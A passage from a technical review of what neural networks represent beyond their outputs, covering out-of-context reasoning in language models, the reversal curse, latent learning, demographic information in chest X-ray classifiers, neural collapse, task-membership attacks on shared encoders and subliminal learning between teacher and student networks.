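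Probes also work best when the experimenter knows what to look for, which Liu and colleagues name as a limitation of their study. They could test for forces and ellipses because physicists had already discovered both. If a large model represented a fact that nobody had thought of, researchers would have no labels for training a probe to find it.

Results about architectures may not carry over from one experiment to another either. Transformers needed the fewest tasks in the experiments of Vafidis and colleagues. But Vafa and colleagues also tested networks in a world where a point moves along a line of five positions, and transformers came last among the trained networks. When two sequences of moves led to the same position, transformers (with a score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect) were less likely to treat the sequences alike than LSTMs (0.78).

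Vafa and colleagues ran one small test on large language models. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. It also measured whether a model recognised an unlabelled quantity from ten examples, not whether it had a representation of force.

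A closer counterpart to Park's experiment is to train a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and then ask it to name the city.

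## Language models trained on scattered clues

When a language model reads a passage, it holds facts about that passage in its activations, which it computes afresh for each prompt. Facts about the world, such as the location of a city, have to come from its weights if the prompt doesn't contain them. The model has to learn such a fact during training and later retrieve it into its activations to answer a question, and either step can fail.

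The heads of a multitask network all use the same h(x), so a single input brings their information together. In language model training, clues about a fact are spread across separate examples, each of which changes the weights only slightly. A joint fact here is one that many examples together determine but none states. Park's small transformers pieced together a map of cities in this way, but they could answer only in the format of their training questions. A large language model has already learned the names and locations of real cities, so one can ask it what it has inferred.

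### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos random code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these cities and others. One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km, which places City 50337 on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. To make the task harder, they left out known cities within 2,000 km of each coded city, added random errors of up to 200 km and rounded the results. Each coded city appeared in 5,045 examples, and the model saw each example once.

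The models then had to name the city each code name stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. When asked which of five foods is common in the city, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%, even though the four wrong ones came from nearby countries. No fine-tuning example mentioned food, so the models had to combine the city's identity with what they already knew about it.

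Two features of the design made this easier. Every prompt, in training and in testing, stated that the codes stood for real cities, which indicated what kind of fact to infer. Treutlein and colleagues also deliberately chose famous cities. With less famous ones, the models' existing bias toward well-known cities outweighed the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to other Turkish cities. They could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French town.

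### Coins, functions and hidden bits

Four other tasks tested different kinds of unstated fact.

| Task | Training examples | Unstated fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of four named coins | Which coins are biased, and which way | Above baseline on the direction of the bias, but failed to tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | Each function's definition | Could define most of the simple functions, but had difficulty when one both multiplied and added |
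| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced them | Poor, but better than baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden bits are odd or even | The value of each bit | 80% probability on the right value |

The mixture task matters because, unlike the other tasks, it has no name, such as "City 50337", for the model to attach its conclusions to. Without one, the models predicted the outputs almost perfectly but were much worse at identifying the functions. They also had difficulty combining several inferred facts, and beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when applying one learned function to the result of another.

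In one version of the coin task, models were asked whether a coin landed heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each training example contained only one. Every model preferred the answer 0.8, whichever coin it had trained on. But models trained on the 0.8 coin gave that answer a higher probability than models trained on the 0.7 coin did, so the difference they had learned showed only in their answer probabilities. From these probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

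Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 was better in all four at stating facts that the training data left unstated. In three of the tasks, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there was in using what it had learned.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that they had not fine-tuned. Without written reasoning, it essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, and it did worse than the fine-tuned models on the function tasks. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably work out the hidden fact during training, since a model that can't infer a city from examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it by recalling examples when questioned. The comparison doesn't show that prompting is generally worse than fine-tuning, because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples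 and the researchers had picked tasks on which fine-tuning worked. A current model that reasons at length could calculate a city's position from a few distances in its prompt.

### How the clues change the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what such fine-tuning changes in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning a single layer was close to adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, because the change pointed along nearly the same line whatever the text was. They then froze the weights and trained only a vector, which they added wherever the code name occurred. The model answered the new questions at least as well as it had after fine-tuning.

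Their explanation is that the model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, which it uses to answer many kinds of question. Training on distances finds a vector that makes the code name act like Tokyo, so the model can then use its knowledge of Japanese food without further learning. On this account, the clues select an existing concept, which would also fit the confusion of Ankara with Istanbul if more familiar concepts are easier to select.

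Wang and colleagues calculated the vector that leads from the activations for the code name to those for the real name. It pointed in a very different direction from the vector they had trained, so the code name doesn't simply become a copy of the real one. Training from other random starting points also gave different vectors. Several directions can apparently have the same effect on the answers, so someone looking for a single direction that represents "Tokyo" might miss what the model learned.

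Whether the model could state what the clues implied also depended on how the researchers fine-tuned it. When they changed all the layers instead of one, a model trained on the same clues could answer hardly any of the new questions about cities and functions. They suspect that it fitted the training examples too closely.

Making such connections can also lead a model to false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five language models that both correct inferences and hallucinations come from associating concepts that occur together. The model tends to infer correctly when the concepts are causally related and to hallucinate when they are not.

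Wang and colleagues' explanation covers only concepts that a model already has. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether a model can form new ones. They made up eight things with nonsense names and divided them into two groups of two pairs each. The members of each group and each pair shared nonsense properties. Sobotka and colleagues mixed sentences about these properties into ordinary training text without mentioning the groups.

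Sobotka and colleagues also taught the models another property of just one thing in a pair. The models then gave its partner a higher probability of having that property than of having similar properties taught for things outside the pair. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. In a model with one billion parameters, grouping the things by the similarity of their hidden states recovered the whole arrangement exactly. The groups were a joint fact that the model had represented, although the researchers measured probabilities and did not ask the model to describe the groups.

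Larger models made weaker inferences of this kind when the amount of data was fixed. They memorised individual facts faster, which Sobotka and colleagues think made them less likely to learn what the facts had in common. This agrees with learning theory, where the benefit of sharing a representation depends on limiting its complexity. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 doesn't contradict this finding, because the facts in those tasks were about cities and functions that both models already knew.

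### Memorised biographies

A model can also fail to state a fact that its training text states outright. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small language model from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

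When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered just 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model, more training and other fine-tuning methods did not solve the problem. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference by running biographies through the trained model and using probes to predict each fact from the final hidden layer at several points in the text. When the model had been trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict Meta from Anya's birth date, birthplace, university and subject rather than from her name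 alone, so a question that gives only her name lacks the necessary cue. When the model had been trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text stated any of them.

Shuffling works because it lets any of the six facts come right after the name, where the model can predict the fact only from the name. Each order gives the model a different prediction task about the same person, and the name is the one cue that all of these tasks share. Birth dates, which always followed the name in the single biographies, support this explanation. The model answered 33% of questions about them correctly, far more than for the other facts. Rewording without shuffling raised overall accuracy only to 41%.

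In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's name and probed for the six facts. The probe's accuracy closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions. When the model hadn't linked a fact to the name during its original training, fine-tuning on questions usually couldn't fix this. These facts could be decoded only from activations that the question didn't produce.

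A model can learn to recall a fact from a single version if other facts in its training data appear in several versions. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Its accuracy on questions about the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Training on the celebrities had taught the model to attach facts to names in general. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

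Mixing questions about half the people into the original training also raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, with only one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test.

### The reversal curse

In the same month, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on sentences about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) summarises that when a prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random word.

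Later work traced much of the failure to next-word prediction, which gives a model practice in going from Daphne Barrington to the film but not from the film to her. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on a reversal task, while GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also got much better results by training on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order.

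A model that gets better at answering reversed questions may not have stored a single fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore missing words, with most facts appearing in both directions and the test facts in only one. On fictional celebrities, the older language model BERT answered 86% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 3 4B answered 45%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the models never had to restore the name that the reversed question asked for.

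Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations at the point where the models produce their answers, and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe also couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from steps to certain other facts, including unrelated ones in Gemma. The models seemed to have stored each direction separately, although the probe couldn't rule out a nonlinear link.

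Function inversion in *Connecting the Dots* looks like an exception to the reversal curse, because the models had seen only outputs following inputs but could still work out an input from its output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the curse didn't apply because the functions were simple and the models already knew how to invert functions. The link between a celebrity and her film is arbitrary, so no general skill can recover her name from the film.

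### Information that is tied to a task

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. They argue that neural networks mostly fail at what psychologists call latent learning, which is learning something that is of no use at the time. Rats showed this kind of learning in experiments from the 1920s onwards. They explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and when they later needed food or water, they went straight to where they had passed it.

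In the clearest experiment, a transformer learned many codebooks, each listing replacements for 40 symbols. Some training texts gave the full list, and others used it to encode a message. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the list but never in an encoded message. After training, the model could recite these entries, and it could encode the symbols correctly when the list was in the prompt. Without the list, its accuracy on messages made of these symbols was close to zero.

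The model had thus learned both the information and the skill but couldn't combine them. It hadn't ignored the unused entries, because its training required it to predict them whenever it produced the list. In effect, the network learned reciting an entry and using it as separate abilities.

Similar failures occurred in mazes. Agents practised walking to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and often passed the other five on the way. They did much worse when the goal was one of those five, although they sometimes found it by exploring.

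Park's seven-task network did better in one respect, since learning new cities through angles also improved its answers to other questions about them. One likely reason is that two coordinates determine everything the questions asked about a city, so the tasks could share those coordinates. Entries in a codebook are arbitrary, so knowing 35 of them doesn't help predict the other five. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar contrast in a dataset about categories of things. The model handled reversed facts fairly well when similar things had similar properties (most birds have wings, for example). It did worse when the researchers chose questions for which such associations helped less.

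### Putting the information back into the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues tested retrieval as a remedy. Before the model answers, the system adds relevant training texts to its prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. This nearly solved the codebook and reversal tests. With the relevant texts in its prompt, the model only has to do what it has already practised.

The experiment shows what retrieval could achieve under ideal conditions, because the researchers always included a relevant text. A real system would have to find that text, perhaps from a question that shares few words with it. The model also needs practice at using information in its prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training texts that gave this practice, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks. In the mazes, retrieval helped, but the agents were still far worse at reaching the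 five unpractised objects than the others.

Another approach is to add the missing inferences to the training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) proposes having a model draw conclusions from texts in its prompt and then fine-tuning it on those conclusions. This improved the model's performance on several kinds of question, but someone has to decide during training which conclusions will be useful later. With retrieval, that decision can wait until someone asks a question.

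Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Treutlein and colleagues, whose models did better after fine-tuning than with examples in the prompt. Identifying a city or a biased coin meant combining many noisy clues, which training does by changing the model slightly for each one. Every clue about a city also changed how the model treated the city's code name, which appeared again in the later questions. In the codebook and reversal tests, a single text gave the complete answer, and the hard part was recalling it in response to a kind of question the model had not practised. A model can use a clear statement in its prompt to answer questions in either direction, but after training on that statement, it may recall the answer only when given the cue used in training.

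### Recall in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in much larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original text leading up to it. By this test, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. To count as knowing a fact, a model also had to answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. Without reasoning first, these models failed to do this for a quarter to a third of the facts. With reasoning, they failed for 11–12%.

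GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had stored and 74% of reversed ones. Reasoning reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the connection in both directions and that the difficulty lies only in recalling it.

Another possible explanation is that the model checks each candidate answer using only the direct form of the fact. Suppose the question is which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, and one of the options is Oasis. The model can recall where each band first played and choose the one that matches. Reasoning might work similarly if the model thinks of several bands and checks each one. Either way, the model would reach the right answer without having stored the reversed fact. The Wikipedia test can't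 show which explanation is right, because the models may have seen many of the facts stated in both directions during training.

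## Facts found inside classifiers that no output asked for

Image classifiers are usually trained for a narrow task, such as labeling a face as male or female or identifying diseases on an X-ray. Several research groups have probed such classifiers and recovered attributes that were not among the training labels, including a person's race or identity. The classifiers appear not to use most of these attributes, but further tests are needed to find out whether that is true and whether the attributes come from training at all.

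### Identity in a gender classifier

In an early demonstration, *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) trained small networks on seven datasets, each with a single target, then trained a probe to predict a different attribute from the last hidden layer. The face classifiers had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by two ordinary layers of 128 and 64 units. The face images were only 50 by 50 pixels. The probe was a network with two hidden layers, so it could find more than a linear probe could. The table gives results for six of the datasets.

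| Training target | Accuracy on target | Attribute probed | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (FaceScrub) | 98.8% | Which of 500 people | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| Gender (UTKFace) | 90.4% | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | 91.4% | Which of 365 scene types | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Age of a tweet's author | 76.2% | Which of 151 authors | 38.5% | 6.9% |
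| Score of a review | 57.8% | Which of 137 authors | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| Mortality risk from health records | 84.3% | Age band | 32.5% | 16.0% |

The gender label gives some information about who is in the picture, but someone who knew only the gender and always guessed the most common man or woman in the dataset would be right at most 2.8% of the time. The hidden layer therefore contained much more information about identity than the correct gender label did.

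Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. Probes still recovered race from these classifiers with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as before. The classifiers can't have learned from examples to tell races apart, because they saw only one race in training. General features of faces, such as tone and shape, were apparently enough for the probes to recover race.

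These accuracies don't show how much the training contributed, because Song and Shmatikov compared them with guessing, not with a probe on an untrained network. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, they put a new classifier on top of the trained convolutional layers, fine-tuned it on a small set of examples of the second attribute, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same examples. The reused layers gave better results on every dataset except the health records. For identifying people in FaceScrub, the advantage was 7 to 15 percentage points.

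### Attempts to remove the attribute

Song and Shmatikov tried two ways of censoring the attribute. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the hidden layer, while the classifier learns to do its own task and make the second network fail. The other method penalizes the information that the hidden layer keeps about the input and the attribute.

Adversarial training reduced the probe's accuracy at predicting identity in FaceScrub only from 33.7% to 30.2%. On tweets, it reduced the probe's accuracy at predicting authorship from 38.5% to 34.3%, but reduced the classifier's accuracy on its own task far more, from 76.2% to 58.0%.

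Some of the censored information remained in a form the probe couldn't easily decode. To recover it, Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network to predict the attribute, then learned a transformation from the censored layer to a layer of that network. After adversarial training on UTKFace, this raised the accuracy of predicting race from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the 62.2% without censoring.

They concluded that censoring can't prevent a network from learning such attributes without destroying its accuracy. Their results on scenes don't fully support this. The penalty method reduced the accuracy for scene type from 31.0% to 2.3%, and the recovery method raised it only to 3.1%. Accuracy on telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones fell by 1.6 percentage points.

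Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a network to keep disease features separate from age, sex and ethnicity. By their own measure, this removed 59% of the demographic structure in the features and slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy. A stronger probe might find demographic information that this measure missed.

### Race in chest X-rays

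Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and on chest X-rays the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

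Obvious differences between patients didn't explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The information was also spread across the image, since a ninth of the picture was usually almost as good as the whole. The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately, apparently through other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

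In their main experiments, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on race labels, which showed that X-rays contain information about race but not whether a network trained on disease labels learns it. They also retrained the last layer of a disease classifier to predict race, and when this worked, they concluded that such classifiers probably use race in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) argued in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that this test can't support that conclusion. A new last layer can give weight to features that the disease outputs combine differently or ignore.

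Glocker and colleagues trained a network with a shared representation of 1,024 numbers and 14 outputs, each for a different condition or for the absence of disease. They used 76,205 scans from the CheXpert dataset, froze the network and trained a new last layer to predict race.

### Four controls on a probe

The first control checks whether the probe has memorised its training examples. One could label each patient "red" or "blue" at random, train the same probe on some of each patient's scans and test it on the others. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising patients and memorising their labels. If it predicted colour nearly as well as race, memorisation could explain most of the result for race. A simpler precaution is to test the probe on new patients. Glocker and colleagues did this, so memorisation could not have helped their probe.

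The second control is to probe a network that was never trained on the task. Glocker and colleagues probed one with random weights and another trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They also trained a disease classifier only on White patients. The table shows the AUC for recognising each racial group.

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
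| Disease classifier, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Random weights account for most of the improvement over guessing, and training on ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects accounts for the rest. Training to detect disease added practically nothing. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.77 for predicting race from another X-ray classifier and concludes that the model encodes race although nobody trained it to. That may be true, but such a result is easy to misread without this control, because the ImageNet network did as well with no training on X-rays.

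The third control, as in the small artificial worlds, is to check how easily a simple model can read the fact from the input alone. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite earlier work in which a model recognised race from the number of pixels at each level of grey, without their positions. They took precautions such as using only frontal views and one scan per patient, and a probe for race in their own disease classifier reached an AUC of only 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs made no difference at the original hospital, but on scans from another hospital it lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis.

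None of these three controls shows whether the classifier uses the fact. That takes an intervention, which is the fourth control. In the simplest version, v is a vector of length 1 in the direction that the probe reads, and the experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

The new representation has no component along v and is otherwise unchanged. A control that removes a random direction instead is also needed, since any damage to the hidden layer may change some outputs.

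After removing a direction from a layer, an experimenter can keep the original head to test whether it relied on that direction, or train a new head to test whether a classifier can do without it. The new head may use a substitute from elsewhere in the layer.

Glocker and colleagues left all the directions in place and checked whether the main directions of variation in the hidden layer separated patients by race as well as by disease. In the disease classifier, they saw separation by age but no obvious separation by race or sex. They then trained a second network with additional heads for race and sex. It recognised race much better, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe on the disease classifier. Race and disease varied along different directions, and the second network's diagnoses were no more accurate.

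This suggests that the disease outputs made little use of race, but Glocker and colleagues were cautious because looking at plots can miss weak relationships. Statistical tests found some association between race and the outputs. The classifiers also detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, less well in Black patients, even after the researchers balanced the test set for age and disease.

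### Encoding and unequal errors

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the connection on a much larger scale, with 3,456 models trained on one X-ray dataset. For each model, the researchers measured how well a probe could read an attribute and how much the rate of missed disease differed between two groups of patients. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps between the groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise scans without disease, and 0.71 for race when the task was to detect pleural effusion.

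The correlation between demographic encoding and the gaps might have another cause, such as a change in training settings that increases both. But adversarial methods that removed the attribute also narrowed the gaps, and they reduced accuracy only slightly. Among accurate models, those that encoded demographics least tended to have smaller gaps in data from other hospitals than those chosen for their small gaps in the original data.

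In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the age, sex and race information that a linear classifier could read from the embeddings, or final hidden activations, of ready-made image encoders. They then trained new disease heads on the edited embeddings. With the BiomedCLIP encoder, heads trained on the original embeddings misclassified sick patients as healthy more often among those under 40 than in the largest age group. The gap was 16.7 percentage points, and erasure reduced it to 5.4.

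The heads had therefore relied on something that varied with age, though perhaps not age itself. Older patients have more disease, so the erased directions could also carry real signs of illness, and erasing them did slightly reduce diagnostic accuracy. For race, the gap between Black and White patients also narrowed, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

The erasure was also incomplete. For an encoder called RAD-DINO, it reduced the AUC of a linear probe for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 0.994. The amount of usable information about sex therefore depended on the probe.

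How much information a network encodes about an attribute is a poor guide to how much it uses that information. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) compared several medical image encoders. In one set of eye images, a linear probe could read less about age from the encoder DINOv2 than from a specialised encoder, yet DINOv2's disease predictions worsened most when the researchers erased the age information. In another set, its predictions worsened least. These results may be compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, who compared networks with the same architecture. Between very different encoders, the amount a probe can read may depend more on how detailed the embeddings are in general.

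### Why the layer matters

Late in training, when a classifier already labels all its training examples correctly, its last hidden layer often undergoes neural collapse. The activations for all examples with the same label move towards a single point, their average. If the collapse were complete, the layer would contain only the label, so a probe could find no other facts about the example there.

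Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested how completely a network collapses images with the same label into one cluster. They merged a dataset's ten kinds of picture in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs shared one label and cats and ships another. In its last hidden layer, a network trained on the five merged labels first formed ten clusters, which later collapsed into five. Each of the five still contained two smaller clusters after 1,000 passes through the data.

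They separated the smaller clusters with an algorithm that had no access to the original labels, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish all ten groups. On new images, it recovered the original labels with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten. A network can therefore retain information in differences that are tiny compared with the distances between classes. This was probably a favourable case, because dogs and airplanes look very different, while an attribute such as race changes an X-ray much less visibly.

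Training on more tasks leaves more information in the last layer, even if that layer collapses. Complete collapse leaves two points when there is one yes-or-no label, but with 14 such labels, as in the X-ray classifiers, it can leave a point for every combination of answers that occurs, up to 16,384. Joint facts would survive, but facts that the labels don't determine would not. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, a 2023 paper, found a more general form of collapse in networks that give several labels to one image, so training on many labels doesn't prevent collapse.

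Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, examined networks that learn tasks one after another, with a separate head for each. Each head's classes collapsed, but the tasks did not settle into one common arrangement. For n tasks with K classes each, the class averages could occupy up to n(K − 1) dimensions, so ten tasks with ten classes each could occupy 90, compared with nine for a single task. Those dimensions separate the tasks' own classes, so we can infer little about unrelated attributes from their number.

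They also found that a linear probe could often still distinguish an old task's classes after the network's own outputs for that task had become unreliable. According to their theory, this happens because, once the current task's classes have collapsed, training changes the representation only within the span of those classes' averages. Outside that span, what remains of the old class averages changes only through weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Each step multiplies this remainder by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, the remainder would halve in about 139,000 steps.

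Earlier layers can also keep information that the last layer loses. Song and Shmatikov censored identity in one layer of the FaceScrub gender classifier at a time, then reused each layer to identify people. When they censored the last layer at medium strength, reusing it gave a 5.0-point advantage over training from scratch, while reusing the layer before it gave a 7.2-point advantage. Censoring any of the first three layers mostly removed the advantage, but at the highest strength it also lowered gender accuracy by 20 to 45 percentage points. So even if a probe doesn't find a fact in the last layer, an earlier layer may still contain it.

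### Inferring which tasks trained an encoder

A shared representation can also reveal facts about its training. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) examines whether someone who sees only embeddings can tell if a particular task was part of the training. For example, a task could be all the photographs of one person, with a head that recognises features such as glasses or blond hair.

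They explain the principle with averages. Suppose each task has its own true average, a list of d numbers that vary around an overall average μ̄ with variance σ̄². Training takes N noisy points from each of T tasks, with noise variance σ², and publishes the average of them all, μ̂. An attacker who knows μ̄ takes the average μ_B of a few points from one task and calculates

z = (μ̂ − μ̄)·(μ_B − μ̄).

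If the task was not used in training, the two deviations are unrelated and z is zero on average. If the task was used, its own deviation makes up 1/T of the published one, and z is dσ̄²/T on average. An attacker who has actual training points gets a slightly higher average, (d/T)(σ̄² + σ²/N), because both deviations contain some of the same noise.

With d = T = 256, N = 8 and both variances equal to 1, these averages are 1 and 1.125. For a batch of four points from a task not used in training, z varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a single guess is unreliable but better than chance.

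For neural networks, the attacker collects the embeddings of several examples from one task and measures how similar they are. The table shows how often this attack was right when half of the tasks were used in training, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset and task | New examples | Actual training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs, one person | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Celebrity photographs, one facial attribute | 52.5% | 68.9% |
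| Stack Overflow posts, one user | 58.2% | 98.7% |
| Stack Overflow posts, one topic | 85.9% | 87.0% |

The attack on people and users worked mainly when the attacker already had the training examples, so much of what it detected was memory of those examples. The attack on topics worked almost as well with new posts as with the training posts, because an encoder that learns to recognise posts about the programming language Python, for example, has to learn features that also apply to new posts about Python.

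The pattern across several embeddings gives evidence that a task was part of the encoder's training, which no single embedding shows. This evidence concerns the encoder's history rather than the person in the photograph. Askari and Golnari found a similar separation for individual patients. How strongly an encoder represented a patient's age, sex or race was almost unrelated to how easily an attacker could tell from the disease outputs that the patient was in the training data.

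### Learning digits from outputs without digit labels

*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes a network that learns to classify handwritten digits from another network's outputs, even though those outputs have no assigned meaning. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has two hidden layers and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary ones. They trained a "teacher" on handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. A "student" with the same starting weights then learned to reproduce the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise.

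The student never received digit images or labels, but it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The shared representation makes this possible. Training on digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, which also changed its auxiliary outputs. The student can reproduce those outputs by making similar changes to its own hidden layers. The student's training didn't use its digit outputs, so the weights leading to them kept their starting values, and its accuracy on digits came entirely from changes in the hidden layers.

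A network with a single hidden weight u shows why the starting weights matter. For an input x, its digit output is ux and its auxiliary output is 2ux, with u starting at 1. If training on digits moves the teacher's u to 1.5, the teacher's auxiliary output becomes 3x. A student with the same starting weights that adjusts only u to match this output also reaches 1.5, so its digit output matches the teacher's. But a student whose auxiliary output starts as −2ux must move u to −1.5 to produce 3x, which gives its digit output the wrong sign.

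Cloud and colleagues' theorem makes the general argument for one small training step. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix J describe how the auxiliary outputs respond to small changes in the shared starting weights. The teacher's auxiliary outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference with learning rate η, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ. The product of this step with the teacher's change is

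Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change. If Δ was itself a small gradient step that improved digit classification, the student's step improves it too, or at worst has no effect. The argument holds for any input images, including noise. With different starting weights, the student would have a different matrix in place of J, and the product could be negative.

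The theorem doesn't cover later steps, when the student's weights have changed. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's training step still pointed slightly towards better digit classification 78% of the time. The step was nearly at right angles to the direction of better classification, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small effects added up. When the researchers removed the helpful component from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student learned the auxiliary outputs just as well as before.

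The change in the student is more than a constant shift in its activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the student could change only its biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input. That student's accuracy on digits stayed close to 10%.

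## How far the internal states of large language models go beyond their answers

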